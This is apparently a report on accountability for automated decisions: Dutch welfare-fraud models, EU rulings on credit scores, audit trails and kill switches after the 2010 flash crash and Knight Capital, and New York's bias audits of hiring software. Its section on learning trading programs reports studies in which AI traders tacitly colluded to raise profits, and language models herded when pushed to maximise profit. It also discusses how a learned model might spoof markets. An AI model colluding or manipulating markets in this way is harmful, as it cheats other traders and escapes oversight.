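The model treated Dutch applicants worse by the last measure and non-Dutch applicants worse by the other three. The dispute over COMPAS was about a similar choice of measure. If groups differ in how often their applications need investigating, an imperfect model cannot treat them equally on all these measures at once. Amsterdam chose the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged as its measure, in order to spread needless investigations evenly.

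The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a committee of 15 that included benefit recipients and their advocates, objected, and the city dropped some inputs in response, including age. In March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment, but the city went ahead. The council had written that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

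In the first test, the city ran the model on about a year of recent applications, and experts re-examined those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city then tested its caseworkers for bias, which agencies rarely do, and found that they tended to err in the opposite direction, against women and Dutch nationals.

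To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, they gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less. Among cases that had not, they did the reverse. This weakened the link the model had learned between traits common among non-Western applicants and a need for investigation. The gap in wrongful flags nearly disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap between parents and other applicants grew. The city had not checked for bias against parents, and the journalists found it later.

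From June to August 2023 the city ran a live pilot on nearly 1,600 applications. Smart Check now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating.

The threshold of 0.56 was probably too low, which would explain the excess of flags. More than half the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers had been flagging only about 7% of people. Raising the threshold would have been easy. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, although some of it may have been chance, since there were so few applications.

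Project staff wanted about another year of testing, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot. He later said that an algorithm with so much bias would have been hard to justify. The project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Stopping was easy because caseworkers could still screen applications by hand, but this returned applicants to a process the city's own analysis had found biased. By mid-2025 the city had postponed a promised report on human bias several times.

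The journalists' audit of Smart Check covered the results of investigations, which the Rotterdam audit did not. Privacy law prevented Amsterdam from sharing individual records, so the journalists designed tests, and the city ran them on the real data and returned only totals. The journalists had to trust the city not to alter the figures. They saw no sign that it had, but the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. Lighthouse Reports suggests this arrangement could be a template for auditing other public systems.

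Even agencies that want to test for discrimination may lack the necessary data. A check for ethnic bias requires some record of ethnicity, which European law protects strictly. In a letter to the finance ministry, the Dutch data protection authority accepted that the tax authority may use such sensitive data for this purpose in exceptional cases (Monterie, 2026, *Belastingdienst mag bijzondere gegevens gebruiken voor discriminatiecontrole*).

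### Would publishing the model help people cheat?

In the SyRI case, the state argued for secrecy on the grounds that people would game a model they understood. This argument is separate from a company's wish to protect trade secrets, and it holds only where someone committing fraud can easily change an input and continue the fraud.

Many inputs in the Dutch models fail that test. Being older lowered a person's score in Rotterdam, but people could not change their age. They could improve their Dutch, which the city already required. In Amsterdam, the record of previous benefits came from the city's own files. Applicants could understate their assets, but anyone hiding money from a welfare office would do that anyway, and investigators could check bank statements.

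SyRI offers examples that better support the state's case for secrecy. One possible indicator was a person who rented several lock-up garages and registered several vehicles in a short time. Someone who knew this could put the vehicles in a friend's name. Another was a couple who claimed benefits from two registered addresses while living together. They could avoid the indicator by registering at the same address, but that would reveal that they lived together. The government had given both examples in public while making the law.

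Secrecy is therefore useful only for a limited set of indicators, the points for each, and the cut-off, since a cheat who knew those could stay just below it. Selecting some people at random, as Rotterdam did alongside its model, also catches cheats who have learned to keep their scores low. Hiding inputs such as sex or language mainly protects the agency from having to defend their use.

A good reason for keeping a model from the public does not justify keeping it from an auditor or judge who is bound to confidentiality. It also does not justify hiding from the people investigated, once the investigation is over, that a score prompted it.

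### The algorithm register

The Dutch government's public register of algorithms opened in December 2022 with 109 entries, according to Gemeente.nu's *Meerderheid gemeenten publiceert geen risico-algoritmes* (2024). It had 1,421 entries by April 2026, and 513 organisations had joined by June, according to the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026). The government does not know how many algorithms are missing. In October 2024 the Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems that the national government was using or had tested, and only 5% of them were in the register, according to Dutch News' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024). The finance ministry said in a 2025 letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the tax authority had identified 84 algorithms for the register and had published 35 entries.

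Some omissions are deliberate. The justice ministries told the Tweede Kamer that they may withhold information where publishing it would harm criminal investigations, and that agencies keep internal records in those cases. This is narrower than the secrecy around SyRI, because officials must consider case by case what they can safely release. Other gaps come from poor record-keeping. Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) reported in October that entries were often incomplete and that algorithms bought from outside suppliers were a blind spot.

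Smart Check's entry in the Algorithm Register, titled *Researchworthiness*, is a fair example of a detailed entry. It covers the system's purpose and data sources, the role of staff and the city's risk assessments, but omits the threshold, the weight of each input and the error rates. The city last changed the entry in September 2025 and marked the system as out of use. Yet the entry still includes the claims that Smart Check treats most groups more equally than the existing process and judges applications better than staff do, with no mention that the pilot contradicted both.

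One algorithm at the benefits agency, which runs the childcare benefit, is not registered at all. Since 2022 the agency has used it to find parents who may have to repay large sums and to offer them a personal adviser. More than 1,800 parents had accepted help by June 2024, most of them found by the algorithm. In May 2025 the Court of Audit reported serious flaws, including that colleagues who look for abuse could read the advisers' notes. The agency had planned to register its algorithms in 2026, but this one was still in use and unregistered on 5 December 2026, according to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026).

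## Credit scores in the European Union and the limits of trade secrecy

Dutch agencies kept their fraud models secret so that people would not game them. Credit agencies, which estimate how likely people are to pay their bills, have a further reason for secrecy, since rivals could copy a published formula. In two judgments since 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has limited how far commercial secrecy can stop people from learning why a company turned them down.

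A lender usually knows little about a new applicant. A credit agency keeps records of loans, accounts and unpaid bills, and compares the applicant with earlier borrowers whose records were similar. If many of those borrowers failed to pay, the applicant gets a low score. According to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by Germany's federation of consumer organisations (vzbv), the private German agency SCHUFA holds data on about 68 million people, nearly the whole adult population. Opening a current account or signing a mobile phone contract routinely leads to a credit check.

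EU law protects information as a trade secret if it is not generally known in the trade, has commercial value because it is secret, and belongs to someone who has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A credit-scoring formula can easily meet all three conditions. Its secrecy has commercial value because a competitor who had the formula and similar records could sell the same predictions without having to work out which facts predict missed payments.

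### The rights in Articles 15 and 22

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble's example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treats the article as a ban that applies even if nobody invokes it.

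The ban has three exceptions. A company may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and includes suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision, but Article 22 does not let them opt out of the automated process.

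Under Article 15, people can ask a company what data it holds about them. If the company makes automated decisions that Article 22 covers, it must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the likely consequences. According to the preamble, access should not harm trade secrets, but a company may not cite them to withhold everything.

### SCHUFA and the question of who decides

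A lender refused a loan to a German woman, known in the case as OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held and asked it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but it cited trade secrecy in refusing to say which facts it had used or how much each one counted. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to order more disclosure. OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing a score can itself be an automated decision.

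In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU considered the three conditions of Article 22. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the judges read the word broadly enough to include calculating a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. On whether the score significantly affected applicants, the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

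The judges also saw that a narrower reading would leave applicants with nobody to ask about their scores. SCHUFA, which knew how it had calculated the score, said that it had decided nothing. The bank had made the decision but generally did not know how the score had been calculated.

The CJEU therefore held that producing a score is an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it, so scoring is then unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies. The judgment sets no threshold for "strongly", so a bank whose staff also weigh payslips and savings may fall outside the ruling. An applicant who wants to rely on the ruling needs to know how often the bank overrides a low score, which usually only the bank knows.

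### Dun & Bradstreet Austria and what counts as an explanation

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her not creditworthy. The data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic behind the assessment. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that it did not have to disclose anything more because of a trade secret. The Federal Administrative Court ruled against it in 2019. The agency had given CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting", but the court found that this was not enough for her to understand the result.

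The ruling became final, but the agency added nothing to its explanation. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, declined to do so because it considered the explanation sufficient. CK sued again. An expert appointed by the Vienna Administrative Court said CK needed her data, the formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that earned the same value. The expert said the agency should also list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The court had good reason to want a check, because the information the agency sent CK indicated very good credit, while the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

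In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU reasoned from the purpose of Article 15. People cannot effectively contest a decision if they do not understand the reasons for it, so they have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to meet this requirement. The explanation must show people which of their data the company used. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result.

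A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU ruled this out because the authority or court must weigh the interests case by case.

The judges did not adopt the expert's list. A short explanation can be wrong without the recipient noticing, and CK had grounds for suspicion only because the good score she received was inconsistent with the refusal. An authority that has the formula can check the explanation if it is skilled and willing enough. Its staff have a legal duty of secrecy. Cryptographic methods can prove some facts about a secret formula without revealing it, but the court did not consider them.

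### An invented score and two ways of explaining it

Suppose a phone company accepts applicants who score at least 500, and a credit agency uses this formula:

*S* = 400 + 15*a* − 40*b* − 120*c*

One applicant's file produces the following result.

| Item | On file | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting points | | 400 |
| Years since opening the oldest bank account (*a*) | 10 | +150 |
| Credit applications in the past year (*b*) | 1 | −40 |
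| Unpaid bills (*c*) | 1 | −120 |
| **Score** | | **390** |

An applicant who received only the formula would not know what the letters stood for, what the agency had on file or that the pass mark was 500. "Equal weighting" would be untrue here, and even if true would not help her decide what to dispute.

An adequate explanation would list the three facts and say that the unpaid bill, which an electricity supplier had reported in March, lowered her score the most. It would add that she would have passed without the bill, with 510 points, but would still have failed, with 430, if she had only avoided the credit application. If she had already paid the bill, she would then know what to correct and whom to contact.

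This explanation need not reveal the formula. Suppose the agency tells her the score and the pass mark, and that she would have passed without the bill. She can work out that an unpaid bill lowers a score by at least 110 points, but not that the exact figure is 120. A rival who collected hundreds of such explanations could estimate the weights more closely, so the secret is not entirely safe. But she cannot learn from the explanation whether the deduction is fair, or whether the formula is less accurate for some groups than for others. An auditor would need many people's scores and later payment records to find that out.

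### Germany's exception for scoring

After the SCHUFA judgment, German agencies needed a legal basis for scores that lenders relied on heavily. The existing German law covered the use of scores but not their production, and the Wiesbaden court doubted that it was a sufficient basis. Parliament passed a replacement on 17 April 2026, according to the law firm Noerr's *Act implementing the Consumer Credit Directive 2023 passed* (2026).

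The new section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act took effect on 20 November 2026. It uses the exception for national law, so the right not to face a purely automated decision no longer applies to scoring that meets the section's conditions. Scores may not use sensitive data such as health data, or age, sex, names, social media data, addresses, or payments into and out of bank accounts. The text is in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), a report by parliament's legal affairs committee.

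On request, the company that produces a score must disclose:

- the personal data and criteria it used;
- the relative weight of the criteria that influence the score most;
- how much the score can be relied on to show;
- the scores it has produced and who received them.

It must keep this information for a year, which creates a modest audit trail. People can also contest a decision based on a score and have a human make it. Section 37a has no exception of its own for trade secrets, and its duty to disclose weights is more specific than anything the CJEU required.

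Section 37a may still face a legal challenge. CRIF's *Änderungen des §37a BDSG für mehr Rechtssicherheit* (2024), a lobbying entry by another credit agency, describes the draft as partly contrary to EU law. In both judgments, the CJEU said that national law may not fix in advance the outcome of a balancing test that the GDPR leaves to individual cases. The court rejected Austria's rule on trade secrets on that ground, and an agency might use the same argument against Germany's flat bans on certain data.

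### What SCHUFA has changed

By March 2026 SCHUFA had introduced a score of 100 to 999 points, based on twelve criteria, that replaces six separate scores for different industries. SCHUFA says consumers and companies now see the same number for the first time. Consumers also have access to far more information than OQ received. According to PwC Legal, SCHUFA has published the criteria, their relative influence and the direction in which each affects the score, so people can in principle reproduce their own scores.

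SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score* reports that only about 25% of former industry-score customers use the new score, and SCHUFA expects about 50% to use it by the end of 2026. Banks generally need their supervisor's approval to switch. Until a bank does, an applicant may study a clear, published score while the bank relies on an older one, which is close to what went wrong for CK.

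The consumer federation examined complaints that its advice centres received between March and May 2026. One man with more than €300,000 in accessible savings and no debts scored 695 and could not see why. Some people who asked SCHUFA about their own scores got general descriptions of the method. Another man wanted to correct the record of how long he had lived at his address, and SCHUFA asked for a registration certificate that he would have to pay for. If the new ban on address data covers length of residence as well as location, SCHUFA will have to drop that criterion too. The federation selected striking cases, so they do not show how common such problems are.

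The ban on using age may have less effect than it seems, because other criteria can partly stand in for age, much as language skills stood in for migrant background in Rotterdam. A 22-year-old complained that short contract and housing histories had lowered his score. Others objected to a criterion based on the age of a person's oldest credit card, which disadvantages young people because no one aged 22 can have held a card for 15 years.

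### Can anyone leave credit scoring?

An applicant can try another lender, but that lender may buy the same score. SCHUFA has competitors, but the customers who choose between them are lenders. Borrowers who dislike an agency therefore put little commercial pressure on it by switching lenders.

A short credit history can lower a person's score, as the complaints show, so people who avoid loans and credit cards to leave few records may be marked down for it. Lenders have reason to be cautious, because without a record they cannot tell a careful person from a bad risk. Asking for a human decision does not let people avoid scoring either, because the person deciding may look at the same score. Some American rules on hiring software let people opt out in advance, but section 37a provides for a human decision only after someone contests the automated one.

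Scoring can also discourage people from leaving other companies. Some people told the advice centres that they had lost points for changing banks, electricity suppliers or phone companies, and that they now felt pressure to consider their score before switching. SCHUFA says it is working on how it treats contracts that have ended. According to PwC Legal, the new score does address an older complaint that people lost points merely for comparing offers.

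### The lenders' case

Lenders want accurate scores because bad loans cost them money. Bad loans can also ruin borrowers. The industry association Bitkom (2026) argued that a flat ban on address and account data would endanger fraud prevention and harm consumers. In the committee, the opposition party AfD added that less informative scores could lead to loans people cannot afford, and that applicants would consent to the use of more data to get better terms.

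The committee replied that section 37a does not cover fraud checks such as matching addresses in online shops, or laws that require lenders to consider income. It justified the bans by citing the risk of discrimination and how much bank payments reveal about private life. The bans may still make scores less accurate. The man with €300,000 might have scored better if SCHUFA could have seen his finances. But this concern is about what data credit agencies may use, and it does not justify refusing to explain a score.

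As with the Dutch fraud models, the risk of gaming depends on the criterion. Lenders benefit when someone pays an overdue bill to raise a score, but someone who opens a credit card early and never uses it may gain points without becoming more likely to repay. SCHUFA has published its criteria anyway, which suggests that it considers the risk manageable.

The Deutscher Bundestag report estimates that the new duties will cost about a dozen companies a combined €346,000 a year, plus a one-time €131,000. About half the yearly sum is for handling an expected 20,000 challenges, at 15 minutes each and €34 an hour. Fifteen minutes is enough to find a file and write a letter, but hardly enough to reconsider a decision. The estimate also leaves out lenders, which must offer human review of their own automated decisions. Even at two hours per challenge, though, reviews would cost the agencies €1.36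 million a year, or 17 cents for each of the eight million consumer requests the report assumes they receive annually.

### The proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The amendment would let a company rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. Member states agreed their negotiating position on the package on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Cornelißen reported in *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) that the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. The Council and Parliament must then negotiate a common text, and the present Article 22 remains in force until they adopt one.

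## Automated trading, its audit trail and its off switches

Borrowers who distrust a credit score have almost no alternative, but a stock trader's program can cancel its orders and leave the market in a fraction of a second. On 6 May 2010 so many programs did this at once that some American shares briefly sold for a cent. Regulators struggled to work out what had happened, and then ordered the creation of one of the world's largest audit trails.

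### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned against a fall in the market. E-minis are futures that follow the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

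The company used a program that sold the contracts at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. It could have sold them in one block or had a person manage the sale, as WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* points out. The sale took 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of as many contracts had taken the company more than five hours.

Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold more than a few thousand contracts. Once they had bought about 3,300 contracts, they started selling, often to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the company's program sold faster. A program set to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume would sell 9,000 contracts after a minute in which 100,000 were traded. If traders then doubled the volume to 200,000 by passing the same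 contracts around, it would sell 18,000, even with no new buyers.

The E-mini's price fell about 3% in the four minutes before 2:45. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Offers to buy had shrunk to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price fell another 1.7%. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. During the pause, selling pressure eased somewhat and buyers returned. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to recover.

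Trading in individual shares was still disrupted. Market makers, the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell, had set their programs to pause after sudden price movements, and many of the programs paused. Other market makers withdrew entirely. Some sell orders could then be matched only with "stub quotes", absurd prices that market makers posted when they had to quote a price but did not want to trade. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier, some at a cent and others at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

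The sale was probably not the only cause. The company's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, and it sold the remaining 40,000 or so over the next few minutes while prices were rising. The regulators' report had not mentioned Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, but in 2015 American prosecutors charged him with contributing to the crash by placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel, a practice known as spoofing. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing the next year.

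### Why the reconstruction took almost five months

According to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, the regulators published preliminary findings on 18 May and the final report on 30 September, 147 days after the roughly half hour of trading it explained.

All E-minis trade on one exchange, but shares trade on many exchanges and private venues. Gensler (2023), then the SEC's chair, recalled that regulators had no consolidated order data readily available during the crash. Some exchanges kept audit trails, but these differed in scope, format and accuracy.

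Regulators could also ask brokers for trading records through a system called electronic blue sheets. But that system covers only completed trades, as the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) explains, so it could not show the buyers' withdrawals that made the crash so severe. Investigators who combined several sources had to convert them to one format and match records that sometimes had no identifier in common.

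### How the Consolidated Audit Trail follows an order

The SEC proposed a single audit trail three weeks after the crash and adopted a rule requiring it in 2012. It approved the exchanges' plan for this Consolidated Audit Trail in 2016, and the exchanges declared the system complete in July 2024, fourteen years after the crash.

Brokers and exchanges report each stage of an order, including its receipt, any transfer to another firm, and any change, cancellation or trade. Each firm uses its own order numbers, so the central database has to link them. Suppose an investor asks a broker to buy 1,000 shares, and the broker divides the order between an exchange and a trading firm. In simplified form, the reports would look like this:

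| Event | Reported by | Order numbers in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Broker receives an order for 1,000 shares | Broker | A1 |
| Broker sends 600 to the exchange | Broker | A1, R1 |
| Exchange receives 600 | Exchange | R1, X1 |
| Exchange completes a trade for 600 | Exchange | X1 |
| Broker sends 400 to the trading firm | Broker | A1, R2 |
| Trading firm receives 400 | Trading firm | R2, F1 |
| Trading firm cancels 400 without a trade | Trading firm | F1 |

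The broker and the exchange both report R1, which links A1 to X1. R2 links A1 to F1 in the same way. The database then gives the whole chain one number, so an investigator can retrieve all seven events together. The blue sheets would show only the trade for 600 shares.

The record covers shares and options but not futures, so it would have missed the E-mini sales that set off the flash crash. It can also put events in the wrong order, because firms' clocks differ. Rules that the SEC proposed in November 2026 would require most firms' clocks to be within 50 milliseconds of federal time, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). If one firm's clock ran 50 milliseconds fast and another's ran 50 slow, the record could reverse two events almost a tenth of a second apart. The database can help explain a crash but cannot stop one, because it is a historical record,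 as the exchanges' operating company stressed in proposals that Katten's *A Leaner CAT for 2026* summarises.

### The cost of the records and the fight over who pays

In 2016 the SEC estimated that the Consolidated Audit Trail would cost $55.8 million a year to run, but its initial 2025 budget was more than $248 million. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chair, said costs had "ballooned beyond belief" (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*).

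Much of the increase came from trading volume. The plan anticipated about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the system received 154 trillion in 2024. The cost per record was lower than planned. The 2016 figures imply about $3.80 per million records, while the 2025 budget and the 2024 volume imply about $1.60. After the exchanges and the SEC cut some functions, the budget for 2026 fell to about $156 million.

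The exchanges control the audit trail through a committee on which brokers have no vote. In 2023 the SEC approved a funding scheme that let the exchanges pass all their costs for it on to brokers. The American Securities Association, a trade group, and the trading firm Citadel Securities sued, and in July 2025 the Eleventh Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, struck down the scheme. According to the National Law Review's *A CAT-astrophic Funding Model* (2025), the court objected that the exchanges could shift the whole cost while keeping control, and that the SEC had relied on an outdated analysis. The ruling left the audit trail in place.

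In March 2026 the SEC approved a new scheme that splits the cost of each trade equally between the exchanges, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker. It also bars the exchanges from charging brokers a fee that directly passes on the exchanges' share. The brokers' fees end after March 2028. The same two challengers went back to court within days, and SIFMA, the securities industry's main trade body, supported them in its *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2026).

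On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the audit trail and pay for it with congressional funding. Citadel, SIFMA and the exchange companies Nasdaq and Cboe had all supported public funding, Legis1 reports. Comments are due by 25 January 2027. The change would make one body responsible for both the budget and the results, but Congress could then underfund the audit trail. Investors might not save much, because the SEC generally recovers its funding through fees on share sales.

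### What the database holds about investors

The original plan would have put names, addresses, dates of birth and social security numbers in the same system as every order. The SEC exempted the exchanges from collecting social security numbers and dates of birth in 2020, and from collecting American individuals' names and addresses in February 2025. In January 2026 it dropped the remaining customer information from the requirements and allowed the exchanges to delete what they already held.

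Regulators can still follow one customer's trades across different brokers because the system gives each customer a code. To learn who the customer is, they must ask a broker. This takes longer, but a thief who copied the database would not get a list of names, and officials would find it harder to browse the trading histories of identifiable people.

The American Securities Association had called the system "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" and warned of government surveillance without warrants. But it welcomed the November proposal, which would give the government direct control of the database. The removal of names may help explain its support. Even without names, a detailed trading history may identify a well-known investor, and a rival could infer a firm's strategy from its orders.

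### Knight Capital and the missing off switch

An audit trail helps investigators after an accident, while three other safeguards can limit the damage as it happens. A pre-trade limit blocks an order that is too large, too far from the market price or beyond what the firm can afford. A kill switch cancels a program's outstanding orders and stops it from sending more. A circuit breaker, such as the five-second pause in Chicago, halts trading for everyone.

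Knight Capital, a large American broker, lacked adequate controls of its own on 1 August 2012. Its software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent these to the market. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (Feldman) explains that a technician installing new code missed one server, and nobody checked the work. The old code on that server had once stopped sending orders when the customer's order was filled, but Knight had moved the function that did this and never retested the code.

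When the market opened, the old code began sending orders without stopping. In 45 minutes Knight sent more than four million orders while trying to fill 212 from customers, and it traded 397 million shares, according to Advisor.ca. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that referred to an error, but Knight had not designed these as alerts, and nobody acted on them. While looking for the fault, staff removed the new code from the servers where it was working, which made the problem worse.

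The SEC's order, as quoted by Courthouse News, found that Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the program ran. It had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions accumulated, but had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order.

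The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty against Knight Capital, the first under a 2010 rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their access to the market. The law firm WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* includes among its lessons that firms need controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally. A person stopping the system manually would have been too slow to prevent a large loss. An automatic limit could have stopped the orders within seconds, but Knight would still have had to sell whatever it had already bought.

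### When everyone leaves at once

The market would have been better off if Knight had stopped trading sooner, but the flash crash shows that stopping can also be dangerous. Market makers that paused their programs were protecting themselves from prices that might be wrong. Each withdrawal left the remaining firms to absorb more of the selling and gave them more reason to leave.

Suppose ten firms are ready to buy a company's shares, and each will buy 1,000 for every 1% that the price falls. If someone sells 10,000 shares and *n* firms are present, the price must fall by:

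10 / *n* per cent

With ten firms, the fall is 1%. If two firms have set their programs to withdraw at 1%, and cancel their offers before they buy, the price must fall by 1.25% for the remaining eight to buy all the shares. If three more withdraw at 1.2%, the remaining five will buy all the shares only after a fall of 2%. If those five have set their limits at 2%, nobody is left to buy, whereas with limits of 3%, the price would have stopped falling at 2%.

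Each limit in the example is prudent for the firm that set it, so an auditor who inspected one firm at a time would find nothing wrong. The result depends on how similar the firms' limits are, so a regulator would need to compare many firms' controls or test them together in a simulated market fall.

Hirschman worried that exit would weaken voice, but in a falling market, exit can also cause the market to stop working within minutes. Traders who sell first get the best prices, so even a trader who thinks the fall is a mistake has a reason to sell quickly. Mass withdrawals from blockchain systems can create the same race to get out.

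A circuit breaker stops a rush to sell by suspending everyone's right to trade. After the flash crash, American regulators approved price bands for individual shares and market-wide halts when the S&P 500 falls by 7%, 13% or 20% in a day. The exchanges also banned stub quotes. But a halt can trap someone who urgently needs cash, and traders who expect one may sell early to avoid it. China introduced market-wide breakers in January 2016, with a 15-minute pause after a 5% fall and closure for the day after 7%. The breakers closed the market on two of the first four trading days, and the authorities then suspended their use. The two thresholds were so close together that many traders probably treated the pause as a warning to sell before the market closed.

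### Trading programs that learn

The mutual fund company's program followed a simple rule. Newer programs may learn their own rules, and could become similar without anyone copying. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), the economists Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated a market in which programs learned to trade by trial and error. The programs did not communicate, but they learned to hold back from competing, which raised their profits. In some conditions, this happened because of a shared flaw in how they learned. After an aggressive trade lost money through bad luck, a program stopped using the tactic before testing it enough to show that it usually worked.

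That study concerns profits, not crashes, and its programs are much simpler than a real trading firm's. Experiments with language models offer some reassurance about herding, in which traders ignore their own information and follow others. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee of the Federal Reserve found that the models generally relied more on their own information than human participants had in the same kind of experiment, but could be led to herd when told to maximise profit. Even without herding, if many firms give the same news to the same model, they may all decide to sell before any of them has seen another's order.

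The Consolidated Audit Trail would show that those firms sold together and in what order, to within the accuracy of their clocks, but not why they sold. After the flash crash, regulators could ask the mutual fund company what its program did, and its rule of selling at "9% of the previous minute's volume" was a nearly complete answer. A firm using a learned model would need to have kept the exact version in use and the inputs the model received. An auditor could then rerun the decision with altered inputs, as the reporters did with Rotterdam's welfare model, and see which changes stopped the sale.

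Even a perfect rerun might not settle a legal case. American law defines spoofing by the trader's intention to cancel an order before anyone accepts it. Prosecutors of a human trader can look for that intention in messages or in instructions to a programmer. A model that had learned by trial and error that cancelled orders move prices might leave neither, so prosecutors would have only a long series of cancellations, which honest market makers also produce.

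## Hiring software in the United States, from bias audits to a right to refuse

A job applicant who distrusts an employer's software often has no option but to apply elsewhere. Three American laws try to give applicants more protection. New York City requires employers to have their hiring software audited for bias every year. California's rules, which bind employers from January 2027, include a right to opt out of some automated decisions. A Colorado law that takes effect on the same day lets people ask for a human review after a rejection.

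### New York City's bias audit

Local Law 144, which New York City has enforced since July 2023, forbids employers to use an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, explains that the auditor may not work for the employer or the software vendor, or have a financial interest in either. The auditor does not need the city's approval.

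The audit compares how the tool treats people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, and combinations of these. If the tool picks candidates to go forward, the auditor first works out each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the tool picked. The auditor then divides that rate by the rate of the group that did best:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate

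Suppose a tool selects 200 of 500 men, or 40%, and 120 of 400 women, or 30%. The impact ratio for women is 30 / 40, or 0.75. If the tool had selected women at the same rate as men, it would have selected 40 more women.

Federal agencies have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. New York's Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. Under this law, an employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.3 can post the result and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply. New York therefore relies on applicants, regulators and lawyers to react to what employers publish.

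### What an impact ratio can miss

If the tool in the example had selected 20 of 50 men and 12 of 40 women, the ratio would again be 0.75. But with so few people, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about a third of the time even if the tool treated men and women alike. To detect a real gap reliably, an auditor needs roughly this many people in each of two equal groups:

*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

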